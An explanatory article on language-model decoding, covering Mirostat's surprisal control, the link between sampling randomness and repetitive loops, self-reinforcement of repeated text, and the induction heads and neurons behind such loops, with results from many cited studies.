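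At the second step, "machine" is above the cutoff, so only "cipher" and "code" remain. If the sampler draws "cipher", which has a surprisal of 1 bit, the error is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the cutoff rises to 2.5 + 0.3 = 2.8 bits. Another "cipher" would raise it to 3.1 bits and make "machine" available again. A surprising token lowers the cutoff, which restricts the choice of next token, while a run of predictable tokens raises it.

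The original Mirostat uses Zipf's law to apply its surprisal cutoff. At each step it estimates the Zipf exponent s from about the hundred most probable tokens, finds the rank k whose surprisal equals the cutoff, and samples from the top k tokens. With s = 1 and a vocabulary of N = 50,000 tokens, a target of 3 bits gives a first cutoff of 6 bits and k = 2^6 / 11.4, which is between 5 and 6 tokens. The original adds less computation than Mirostat 2, which doesn't assume Zipf's law. The two performed almost identically in the GPT-2 tests.

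In the 900-token texts, Mirostat brought average surprisal to the target within a few tokens and kept it there. Single 200-token texts with targets of 2, 3, 4 and 5 bits measured 1.99, 3.00, 3.94 and 4.93 bits. Control weakens above about 5 bits because Mirostat can only remove unlikely tokens, so on average it can't make text more surprising than pure sampling. Raising surprisal further would require removing likely tokens, which the researchers rejected because it would make the text worse.

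Mirostat keeps surprisal at a chosen target, but that doesn't guarantee good text, so the user still has to know which target to choose. With a target of 1 bit, GPT-2 repeatedly wrote that Shannon was assigned to the same naval laboratory. At 3 bits it wrote fluent paragraphs without repeated sentences, although in one of them a company received a call "at 9 A.D." At 6 bits the text drifted from cryptanalysts to rugby and flag design.

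### What the raters preferred

The human evaluation was meant to find that level. The 43 raters, from the University of Illinois and the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, each read nine 300-token texts without knowing where they came from. Mirostat and top-p had each produced four of the texts, one at each cross-entropy rate of 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 bits. The ninth was the human continuation.

Raters scored the texts at 3 bits highest for fluency, coherence and overall quality, and more than half of the raters took them for human writing. Mirostat and top-p received similar ratings at the same cross-entropy rate, which supports the idea that the level of surprisal matters more than the method that produced it. Mirostat's practical advantage is that it reaches the target level on the first attempt.

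The human continuation measured 5.13 bits over the length the raters saw, and 5.29 over its first 200 tokens. GPT-2's best-rated texts were therefore much more predictable than the human one, and its texts at 5 bits were rated worse than those at 3. The surprisal probably has different sources. The human passage is hard for a small model to predict because it contains facts the model hasn't learned, such as the names of Shannon's co-authors. GPT-2 can reach 5 bits only by drawing unlikely tokens at random, and those rarely fit together. A better model might write well at a higher surprisal, so there is little reason to expect 3 bits to be the right target elsewhere.

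Another limitation is that the test used only one text per sampler and level, so a level could score well because its text happened to be good, and having 43 raters doesn't correct for that. Every text also continued the same passage, so the best level might be different for a poem or a program.

### How Mirostat has fared since

In later comparisons, Mirostat has mostly done worse than other methods. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 decoding methods on Llama2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, tuning each method's settings for each dataset. Mirostat was among the three worst methods on 10 of the 11 datasets for coding, mathematics, summarisation, translation and commonsense questions. On one set of programming problems, the model solved 7.8% with Mirostat and 17.8% with greedy decoding. Mirostat did much better in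 open-ended writing, where its continuations of news articles had the highest MAUVE score of all the methods, 98.5 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for greedy decoding.

The targets probably explain much of this split. Shi and colleagues tried 2.5, 3, 4 and 5. They also report the average entropy of the model's predictions under pure sampling as 1.05 on mathematics problems, 1.21 on programming problems and 2.37 on news. The units are unclear, but even if they are natural-log units, the first two values are only 1.5 and 1.7 bits. Every target was therefore higher than pure sampling could reach on those two tasks. The error would be negative on average, so Mirostat would keep raising the cutoff and soon remove almost nothing. The comparison shows that such targets are bad for code and arithmetic, but it does not show how a target of 0.5 or 1 would have done.

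The mismatch is greater for chat models. The chat version of Llama2-7B averaged between 0.27 and 0.52 on the same three tasks, far below any target that Basu and colleagues recommended for GPT-2. It was also generally less sensitive to the decoding method. On the programming problems, Mirostat's disadvantage shrank to 1.2 percentage points, with a score of 16.0% against 17.2% for greedy decoding.

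Two papers that introduce rival samplers found that Mirostat had the same weakness with newer chat models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared Mirostat, with a target of 3, with their own method on three models at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that another model grades from 1 to 10, Mirostat scored lower in all nine settings, averaging 5.4 against 6.2. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored lower in seven settings, tied in one and scored higher in one, and its average was only 1.2 percentage points lower.

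Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, set Mirostat's target to 5 and had a language model compare creative writing from each sampler with greedy output. At temperature 1, Mirostat's text won about 48% of the time with both Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B. At temperature 3, it won only 1.4% of the time with Llama and 18.0% with Qwen. Top-p won 0.0% and 0.4% at that temperature, while min-p still won 51.6% and 46.6%. Neither paper reports trying lower targets for Mirostat, so these results also partly reflect the settings. But needing a different target for each model and task is a drawback, since Mirostat was meant to avoid that kind of tuning. Ding and colleagues say that samplers of this type have seen little use because they are more complex and harder to tune, and the gains often don't justify the effort.

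Mirostat is still available in llama.cpp. The manual for its server program, in Debian's *llama-server* page as stored in August 2026, lists both versions, which are off by default. Turning either one on makes the program ignore top-k and top-p. The default target is 5 and the default learning rate is 0.1. For a chat model whose tokens average 0.5 bits, these defaults would raise the cutoff by about 0.45 bits per token, from 10 bits at the start to around 55 after a hundred tokens. A cutoff that high excludes practically nothing, so using Mirostat with such a model without lowering the target is, in effect, pure sampling. The manual also lists adaptive-p, a newer sampler built on a similar idea, which favours tokens near a chosen probability and adjusts its target as the text goes on.

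## How does repetition fall as surprisal rises?

In an early comparison of decoding methods, Holtzman and colleagues prompted GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) with the first 1 to 40 tokens of web documents held out from its training data. The model generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. They reported the perplexity of the text and the share of passages that ended in a loop of at least three copies. The table also converts perplexity to bits per token.

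| Method | Perplexity | Bits per token | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.57 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.58 | 73.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 1.80 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 2.78 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 3.36 | 0.66% |
| Human text | 12.38 | 3.63 | 0.28% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 3.71 | 0.36% |
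| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 3.79 | 0.28% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 4.51 | 0.22% |

The looping rate falls from 74% with greedy decoding, at 0.58 bits of surprisal, to less than 1% with top-k, at 2.78 bits. It hardly changes at higher surprisal. Greedy decoding and beam search have almost the same perplexity but very different looping rates, at least partly because wide beams produce shorter texts.

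Holtzman and colleagues argued that a good decoding method should produce text about as surprising to the model as human text. Top-k sampling with k = 640 comes close, and its text loops exactly as often as human text, but they found that it tends to lose coherence at that k. Average surprisal also doesn't measure how much surprisal varies within a text, which is more in human writing than in beam search output.

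### One curve for several samplers

Basu and colleagues measured word-level repetition, which changes more gradually than a yes-or-no looping rate. They again used 200-token texts from the small GPT-2, varied k, p and Mirostat's target, and plotted the percentage of repeated tokens against the cross-entropy rate.

Repetition fell almost linearly as the cross-entropy rate rose, and the points from all three samplers lay on the same curve. Points from top-k sampling at several temperatures did too. For this model, two settings that give the same average surprisal should therefore give about the same amount of word repetition. Larger versions of GPT-2 repeated slightly less at the same cross-entropy rate, so the curve depends somewhat on the model.

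The researchers ran the same check on CTRL, a Salesforce language model that takes a code specifying the kind of text to write. The relation was again close to linear, but repetition began to fall at a different cross-entropy rate. They suggest that CTRL's vocabulary, training data or training process could explain the difference.

The paper plots these results but doesn't give a slope or a measure of fit. Its appendix includes ten 200-token GPT-2 continuations of the paragraph about Shannon and Turing, which give a rough idea of both. The table below counts words instead of tokens, ignoring case and punctuation.

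| Bits per token | Source of the text | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | Mirostat, target 1 | 81% |
| 1.47 | Top-p, p = 0.4 | 74% |
| 1.83 | Mirostat, target 1.8 | 60% |
| 1.89 | Top-p, p = 0.4 | 63% |
| 1.99 | Mirostat, target 2 | 72% |
| 3.00 | Mirostat, target 3 | 41% |
| 3.94 | Mirostat, target 4 | 40% |
| 4.93 | Mirostat, target 5 | 29% |
| 5.29 | Human | 37% |
| 5.74 | Mirostat, target 6 | 33% |
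| 6.34 | Pure sampling | 20% |

In a linear fit to the ten model texts, the share of repeated words falls by about 10 percentage points per bit of surprisal, with a correlation of −0.95. Individual texts differ from the fit by up to 12 points. Near 2 bits, a top-p text with 63% repeated words falls between two Mirostat texts with 60% and 72%, so the choice of sampler makes no visible difference there. The researchers chose which texts to print as illustrations, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the full data.

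The human text repeats more words than the roughly 30% that the line predicts at 5.29 bits. One passage is weak evidence, but the gap may arise because the human author stays on one subject and keeps using its vocabulary. GPT-2 reaches a similar surprisal by jumping between subjects, and each jump brings in new words. Some of the fall in repetition at high surprisal may therefore come from the text drifting off topic.

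The appendix also contains an exception to the rule that the sampler makes no difference. Basu and colleagues tried a version of Mirostat that corrects its cutoff using the average surprisal of all the text so far, instead of the surprisal of the latest token. It controlled surprisal poorly, and its texts had more repeated 6-grams than those of ordinary Mirostat at the same cross-entropy rate. They suggest that the running average changes too slowly to reflect the current surprisal. A text can have an acceptable average and still contain a very predictable, repetitive stretch.

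### Does low surprisal cause repetition?

Basu and colleagues conclude that controlling repetition requires controlling cross-entropy. Their curve alone can't establish this, because repetition also lowers surprisal.

The evidence for that reverse effect is strong, because researchers can write the repetition into the context themselves and measure how the model's probabilities respond, without a sampler. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. Xu and colleagues saw the same rise in loops that a model had generated itself. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on models made smaller by removing some of their parameters, gives an example in which the probabilities of a repeated sentence's tokens soon level off near their maximum.

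A loop can greatly lower a text's average surprisal. Suppose a model writes 100 ordinary tokens at 4 bits each and then loops for 100 tokens at 0.1 bits each. The text averages 2.05 bits, although none of its tokens are near 2 bits. Another text at the same setting that happens not to loop will average 4 bits. Plotting repetition against average surprisal for the two texts would show a downward slope even if surprisal had no effect on repetition.

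Mirostat provides some evidence in the other direction. The researcher sets a target surprisal before the model writes anything, and texts with higher targets contain less repetition. But Mirostat can raise surprisal only by letting the sampler choose from more of the unlikely tokens. The experiment shows that more randomness reduces repetition, and surprisal may just be a good measure of that randomness. Top-k, top-p and temperature also change the amount of randomness, which may be why they share a curve.

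A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. When Basu and colleagues added one to top-k sampling, the generated texts had less repetition at the same cross-entropy rate. Repetition therefore depends on more than average surprisal, even in the small GPT-2.

### Keeping entropy in the human range

Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea in *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* by intervening during generation. They used entropy, which is the average surprisal over the model's distribution for the next token, calculated before a token is drawn. In the invented distribution with "cipher" and "garden", the entropy is 1.74 bits, whichever token the sampler then picks.

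They first ran models on human text and averaged the entropy over short stretches. This average stayed nearly flat as the text went on. For GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, the fitted line starts at about 4.2 bits and declines by only 0.004 bits per token. They defined a band of 1.5 standard deviations on either side of the average, which contains about 87% of the values for human text. They hypothesize that good generated text mostly stays inside this band.

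Greedy decoding and beam search fell far below the band in open-ended writing. Across the decoding settings tested on GPT-2 XL, the share of steps below the band correlated at 0.96 with the repetition score. Beam search spent 59% to 69% of its steps below the band when continuing passages, but only 8% to 15% in translation and summarisation, where it seldom degenerates.

To test whether leaving the band causes the repetition, they built a decoder that is usually greedy. If entropy rises above the band, the decoder samples a token. If entropy stays below the band for several steps in a row, the decoder goes back to where the drop began and takes the next-ranked token there. They then switched off each intervention in turn. The repetition score in the table combines repeats of one to five tokens, and lower is better. The last two columns are for BlenderBot, a small dialogue model.

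| Method | Repetition, Wikipedia | Steps outside band | Repetition, dialogue | Steps outside band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2.54 | 44.7% | 1.23 | 16.2% |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 0.71 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 15.5% |
| Both interventions, with top-k | 0.94 | 13.5% | 0.67 | 13.0% |
| Sampling at high entropy only | 1.06 | 17.8% | 0.73 | 15.5% |
| Going back at low entropy only | 2.12 | 30.8% | 1.17 | 13.6% |
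| Human text | 0.61 | 13.6% | – | – |

Sampling at high entropy accounted for most of the reduction in repetition. Going back at low entropy barely helped. In dialogue, it kept entropy within the human range more often than top-k did, but its repetition score was still more than twice that of top-k. Keeping entropy in that range is evidently not enough to prevent repetition. Adding a little randomness when entropy is high seems to be more effective than making a correction after entropy has fallen too low.

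The same experiments also tested the reverse effect. Beam search with a width of 5 had a repetition score of 2.66 on the Wikipedia passages and spent 58.5% of its steps outside the band. When the researchers blocked repeated 3-grams, the score fell to 0.67 and the share of steps outside the band fell to 17.0%. The decoder was still searching for the most probable text, and no rule directly raised entropy, so much of the original drop in entropy must have come from the repetition itself.

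These experiments support influence in both directions. Too little randomness makes a model more likely to start repeating itself, and the repetition then makes the text more predictable. It is unknown how much of Basu and colleagues' slope comes from each effect. Separating the two would require measuring surprisal just before each loop begins, instead of averaging it over the whole text.

### Repetitive text and newer models

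Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, measured the surprisal of different kinds of bad text under Falcon3-10B, a model released in December 2024. They had GPT-4o answer twenty general questions normally and also in deliberately repetitive, incoherent or bland ways.

| Type of answer | Perplexity | Bits per token | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
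| Normal | 10.79 | 3.43 | 5.04 |
| Repetitive | 1.25 | 0.32 | 3.80 |
| Incoherent | 13.24 | 3.73 | 3.96 |
| Bland | 4.24 | 2.08 | 4.51 |

Repetitive text is thus still very predictable to a model much newer than GPT-2. GPT-4o wrote the answers on instruction and Falcon only scored them, so this result shows how repetition affects surprisal, not how often Falcon would repeat itself at a given surprisal. The bland answers were also more predictable than the normal ones, so a text with a low average surprisal doesn't always loop.

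Correlation dimension is the paper's alternative to perplexity. At each position in a text, the model assigns a log-probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers are the coordinates of a point. If the share of pairs of points that lie within a distance ε of each other grows as ε^d, the correlation dimension is d. A looping text keeps returning to nearly the same few points, which gives a low value. Explicitly repetitive patterns scored 1.83, compared with 6.27 for articles from a philosophy encyclopedia.

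All three kinds of bad answer had a lower dimension than the normal ones, but perplexity was higher for some kinds and lower for others. Dimension might therefore catch problems that average surprisal misses, though it doesn't show which problem an answer has, since repetitive and incoherent answers scored almost the same. Du and Tanaka-Ishii draw an analogy with chaotic systems, describing degeneration as a sudden and generally irreversible collapse into a small region of this space. The four averages in the table don't test that description.

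### Sudden changes with temperature

Other researchers have asked whether repetition disappears abruptly as sampling temperature rises, in a phase transition like the one in which a magnet loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. A phase transition is strictly abrupt only in an infinitely large system, so the researchers look for effects that sharpen as texts get longer.

In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) generated 10,000 texts at each temperature and length without truncation. They used Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and small GPT-2-type models in five other languages. They replaced each word with its part of speech and measured how strongly distant positions in a text were correlated. Below a temperature of about 1, the correlation persisted however far apart the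 positions were, as it does when patterns repeat, while above that temperature it faded with distance.

*States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) reports a similar change in two newer models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini. Each model continued the opening of *Moby-Dick* to a length of 10,000, again without truncation. There were ten texts at each temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen's text looped through a man, a whale and a ship being devoured. Mikhaylovskiy puts the change at about 0.8 but tested temperatures in steps of 0.3, so the data show only that it lies between 0.7 and 1.

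*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) found two temperatures, about 0.02 and 0.5, at which a model's output changed especially quickly. The paper classifies the change at 0.5 as a crossover rather than a phase transition, because a similar change also occurs in a simple model that draws words by overall frequency, ignoring context. The outputs were only ten tokens long, so they could hardly contain loops.

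In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) sampled text at different temperatures without using a neural network. They built an artificial language from a fixed grammar and calculated the exact probability of each next token. The relation between distant tokens changed smoothly with temperature, with no sign of a transition in texts of about a thousand tokens. Nested grammatical structure alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the abrupt change. Trained models may still have one for other reasons, which Kühn and Rosenow describe as an open question.

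Repetition could change abruptly with temperature and still fall in a straight line as surprisal rises. If a small rise in temperature stops a model from looping, average surprisal jumps as repetition drops, so the texts generated before and after the change can lie on the same line. These studies plot their results against temperature, so they don't establish whether repetition falls linearly with surprisal. Nakaishi and colleagues note that some modern models rarely repeat themselves even at low temperatures. They suggest that these models might eventually repeat themselves, but only in texts much longer than people usually request.

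### Can surprisal detect a loop?

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, reject the running sum of entropy minus surprisal as a way to monitor a model as it writes. They call token log-probability "the wrong observable", which seems to reject any use of surprisal for monitoring, since log-probability is surprisal with the sign reversed, but their claim is limited to that sum.

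In the invented distribution, which has an entropy of 1.74 bits, drawing "cipher" adds 0.74 to the total and drawing "garden" subtracts 3.90. For any distribution, these contributions average exactly zero when weighted by how often the sampler draws each token, provided the calculation uses the same probabilities as the sampler. Inside a loop, both entropy and surprisal are close to zero, so the total barely changes while the model repeats itself.

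In a test on artificial streams of tokens, an alarm based on this total went off in 42% of loops and in 63% of healthy streams. Subtracting surprisal from entropy cancels the signal, so raw surprisal doesn't have this flaw. In a loop, the average surprisal of recent tokens drops towards zero. A monitor could detect that drop, but it would still need to distinguish a loop from other predictable text, such as a copied quotation. Ettifouri and colleagues instead add a direct check for repeated text.

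They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 100 school mathematics problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Exact loops were rare. Many responses reached the limit without looping, including 28% of those from the full-precision model. Counting recurring n-grams anywhere in the text was of little use, because they covered more than 60% of the text even in correct solutions. How much repetition is normal therefore depends on the task.

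In very long reasoning texts, a model's confidence can stay above average for thousands of tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared correct and incorrect responses in three settings. The longest unbroken stretch of above-average confidence was between 7,096 and 7,811 tokens in the incorrect responses, which the paper describes as repetitive degeneration, and between 74 and 545 tokens in the correct ones. The paper groups responses by correctness, so it doesn't give a looping rate, but the result fits the drop in surprisal that loops produce in older models.

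Basu and colleagues plotted the share of repeated words against the cross-entropy rate for texts from several samplers, and none of these later studies repeats that measurement. The near-linear relation appears not to have been replicated on a current model, and its numbers almost certainly don't apply to one. At 0.5 bits per token, the line through GPT-2's ten texts implies that about 79% of words are repeats. Shi and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama2-7B averages about 0.5 bits per token on programming and mathematics problems, and it still solves some of them under pure sampling. An instruction-tuned model can be confident because it has learned how an answer should continue, whereas the small GPT-2, when continuing an encyclopedia article, was seldom that confident unless it was repeating itself.

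## Why does a repeated sentence tend to be repeated again?

Each copy of a sentence in the context raises the probability of another copy, an effect researchers call self-reinforcement. Surprisal therefore drops inside a loop. Holtzman and colleagues pointed out the effect in GPT-2, and Xu and colleagues later measured it systematically.

### A hundred copies of one sentence

Xu and colleagues trained a model with 750 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Large, on Wikitext-103. They put a sentence in its context, added up to 100 more copies, and recorded the probability the model gave to each token of each copy. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

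The researchers wrote the copies themselves instead of studying real loops because the model doesn't always loop, and the copies in real loops often contain stray formatting marks or small changes. They also wanted to include sentences the model would never write on its own.

With the sentence "I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They define three measures for each copy:

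- Average token probability is the mean probability of the tokens in that copy.
- The rate of increased token probability is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were in the first occurrence of the sentence.
- The winner rate is the share of tokens that are more probable than in the first occurrence and are also the model's most probable next token.

These invented probabilities show how the measures differ.

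| Token | First occurrence | Second occurrence | Most probable next token the second time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 0.30 | no |
| love | 0.10 | 0.70 | yes |
| oranges | 0.02 | 0.65 | yes |
| . | 0.60 | 0.55 | yes |

The average token probability rises from 0.19 to 0.55. Three of the four tokens become more probable, so the rate of increase is 75%. The winner rate is 50%, because "I" is not the most probable token and the full stop becomes less probable. Greedy decoding would pick a word other than "I", so it would not repeat this sentence. If the text did continue with "I", greedy decoding would copy the rest.

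A single earlier occurrence made more than 90% of tokens more probable, even in the random strings. All three measures rose with further copies and then leveled off. They rose faster and reached higher values for real sentences than for random strings. When the researchers split the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by their initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher.

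Greedy decoding is especially prone to loops because it picks the most probable token at each step. Its sentences therefore tend to have a high probability even before they are repeated, and self-reinforcement affects such sentences most. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences and sometimes picks a token that differs from the repeated sentence.

Xu and colleagues also ran the test on models trained with two earlier methods for reducing repetition. The probabilities still rose with each copy, although their own training method reverses the rise. A model can therefore produce fewer loops in ordinary use and still tend to continue a loop when its context already contains several copies of a sentence.

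Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, looked for self-reinforcement in text that GPT2-XL generated normally by measuring the share of n-grams whose average probability was higher than at their previous occurrence. For 4-grams, the share was 38% with greedy decoding, 4.8% with top-k at k = 5 and 1.7% with top-p at 0.95. An n-gram can only count if it recurs, so a decoder that repeats less gets a lower share even if the model responds to repetition in the same way. The lower shares for top-k and top-p therefore show that sampled text contains fewer repeats, but not that sampling weakens self-reinforcement.

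### Newer models

Chen and Wang extended the test to eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. They repeated English and Chinese sentences up to 200 times. They report log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of continuing the loop to the probability of doing anything else. A continuation probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and 0.95 gives 2.9.

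After one copy, the typical token had a probability above 0.95 in every model. The log-odds climbed steeply over the next few copies and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. Three curves dipped by at most 0.6 after 60 to 110 repetitions. After 200 repetitions, the median log-odds ranged from about 6 for Llama-3.2-3B to about 18 for Gemma-2-9B. The combined probability of all other tokens is 1 in 404 at log-odds of 6 and 1 in 66 million at log-odds of 18.

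Xu and colleagues found a ceiling, whereas most of these curves keep rising. The two results may not conflict, because an increase in log-odds from 6 to 8 raises the probability only from 0.9975 to 0.9997, which looks flat on a plot of probabilities.

These medians describe a typical token, but a loop is most likely to break at its least certain one. If a repeated sentence has 19 nearly certain tokens and one with a probability of 0.7, the loop will break about 30% of the time on each pass under pure sampling. The log-odds therefore measure how strongly a model favours the loop in general, not how long a particular loop will last.

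### How much of a sentence has to repeat?

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* that repetition can make further repetition more likely even when the copies share only one token. They started with random strings, kept some tokens the same in every copy and randomly replaced the others. For instance, the context might contain "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red" and "Apple juice is red", where the first, third and fourth tokens are kept. They repeated each pattern 20 times and measured the probability of the kept tokens in four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters.

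When Yan and colleagues kept only one token the same in every copy, its probability still rose as the copies accumulated. With two adjacent tokens, the average probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several copies. With random tokens between the two, it rose only to about 0.2, and the number of random tokens made little difference. Keeping more tokens strengthened the effect, which Yan and colleagues attribute to each kept token making all the later ones more probable. Larger models showed stronger reinforcement, especially between non-adjacent tokens.

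This may be why a loop can continue even though a line number changes in every copy. The changed number no longer helps predict the next token, but all the other repeated tokens still do.

In the same study, whole sentences showed strong self-reinforcement in all four LLaMA models and in seven of Meta's OPT models, which had between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. Even the probability of random strings approached 1 with repetition, whereas Xu and colleagues had found a weaker effect for them. Yan and colleagues suggest that model size and the amount of training data might explain the difference. They say the earlier model had 150 million parameters, but it had 750 million, six times as many as the smallest OPT model. Training data therefore seems the more likely explanation.

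Self-reinforcement also helps with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from solved examples shown before a question. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B multiple-choice examples that each ended with "Answer:" and a letter. The model relied on this repeated formatting to reply in the same way, because replacing the option labels or the word "Answer:" with equivalents made it much less likely to reply with one of the letters, while hiding the text of the example questions and options did not.

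The same mechanism can cause a model to give a wrong answer. In one case from the paper, LLaMA-65B was given a series of examples that all had the answer "True", then had to judge whether a new sentence was positive. It answered "True" for a sentence about circulation revenue falling by 5%.

### Induction heads

Almost all the models discussed here are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each position. Chen and Wang note that researchers usually attribute the copying in loops to a type of attention head called an induction head.

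An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed them. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, illustrate this with the sequence

a b c d e c d e c d e

The current token is the last "e". The two earlier "e" tokens were both followed by "c", so an induction head attends to those "c" tokens and makes "c" more likely to come next. If the model writes "c", the head can do the same for "d", and so on around the loop.

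In the standard account, this takes two steps. First, a head in an early layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so both "c" positions record that they follow "e". Then the induction head, in a later layer, finds the positions whose preceding token matches the current token and copies from them. The process doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, which fits the finding that even random strings become self-reinforcing.

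A simplified calculation shows how extra copies could strengthen the effect and why it might level off. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among all earlier positions. Suppose a matching position gets 50 times as much weight as any other, the prompt has 100 tokens and the repeated sentence has 20. With one copy, the single match among 120 positions receives 30% of the attention. With five copies, the five matches receive 56%, and with 100 copies the share is 71%. The share levels off at about 72% because each new copy also adds 19 positions that don't match. Real models have many heads with different weights, so this is only an illustration.

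### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui looked for neurons (individual units in the feed-forward networks) that respond to repetition. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. For every neuron, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens before the loop began with the average over the first 30 tokens of the loop.

Only a few neurons had very different activity before and after the repetition began. In Gemma-2B, the four with the largest increase became more active as the loop went on. The neurons that responded most were concentrated in the last layer, with a second, smaller group in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect the repetition and the last-layer neurons make the model copy.

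To test whether these neurons cause loops, the researchers set their activations to zero from the point where a text began to repeat. This removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, more than switching off random neurons did. They concluded that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem. That percentage is hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate when some neurons are switched off.

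They also tried the reverse, increasing the neurons' activations partway through texts that hadn't looped. This caused more of the texts to repeat than activating random neurons did, although random neurons also caused many loops. In one example about kitchen sink drains, the model finished its current sentence and then copied sentences from before the intervention. The neurons seem to make copying more likely, while the earlier text determines what the model copies.

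If repetition neurons simply passed on the output of induction heads, we might expect the two to be in similar layers. Their positions matched partly in Gemma-2B, but not strongly in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. In all three models, some early groups of repetition neurons coincided with a different type of head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token instead of what followed them. Comparing layers gives weak evidence about how the heads and neurons interact, since Hiraoka and Inui didn't switch off the heads to see whether the neurons still responded.

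### Two ways into the same loop

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found signs that different processes can produce the same loop. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written texts and had it continue each one using greedy decoding. About 82% of the continuations fell into a loop. For each of these, they made a second prompt containing only two copies of the looping text. The model continued both prompts with the same loop, though only the second prompt gave it copies to imitate.

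After ordinary writing, the loop's tokens had high probabilities from the beginning. In the prompts made of copies, their probabilities started much lower and rose sharply around the second copy. The design explains part of this difference, because greedy decoding had chosen the looping text as the most probable continuation of the original prompt. The prompts made of copies leave out that context, so the first copy is less probable.

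The researchers then estimated how much each attention head favoured the next token of the loop over the most probable token outside it. Two heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 9, supported the loop in both cases. After ordinary writing, they reached full strength only once the model had produced two copies. This suggests that a loop can begin for other reasons and then trigger the copying that keeps it going.

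Other heads behaved differently in the two cases. After ordinary writing, many heads each contributed a little to the loop, and none strongly counteracted it. In the prompts made of copies, a few heads contributed to the loop, most had little effect, and some counteracted it more strongly as the copies accumulated. The differences were smaller in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, which relied mainly on the same two heads in both cases.

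Mahaut and Franzon also tried top-p sampling, but they describe the outcome inconsistently. In the results section, they report that loops from the prompts made of copies stayed close to the greedy text even at high values of p, while loops after ordinary writing changed their content. But in the discussion, they say that sampling changed the repeated tokens in the prompts made of copies. The evidence for two processes therefore comes mainly from the probabilities and the attention heads. The head measurements are correlational, because they did not disable any heads to see whether the loops stopped.

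### Can changing one neuron stop a loop?

Permanent changes to a few neurons can stop some loops, but the results do not point to a single loop circuit. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tested this on four of Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when asked for a long factual list. In one case, the smallest model, E2B, listed 47 mostly correct constellations and then gave "Volans" for all 41 remaining entries.

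The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the looping token and changed the ones that seemed to contribute most. In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output in layer 10 eliminated all 13 loops among 128 responses. However, almost all of those loops came from the constellation prompt, and the researchers had used the same responses to choose the neuron.

On 96 new responses, the change reduced the number of loops only from 6 to 4, because it stopped five and caused three new ones. Fewer responses ended normally, 81 instead of 90. A version that changed two neurons left only one loop, but the lists became less complete.

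The same approach worked better on other models. The table gives the number of loops in 96 new responses from each model. In 26B, the changes disabled experts, which are blocks of neurons that the model uses only for some tokens.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |
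| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 |

The researchers compared each edit with five random edits of the same size in the same layers. The chosen edit outperformed all five random edits most clearly in E4B. In 26B, it did no better than random edits, so there is little reason to think the chosen experts had a special role.

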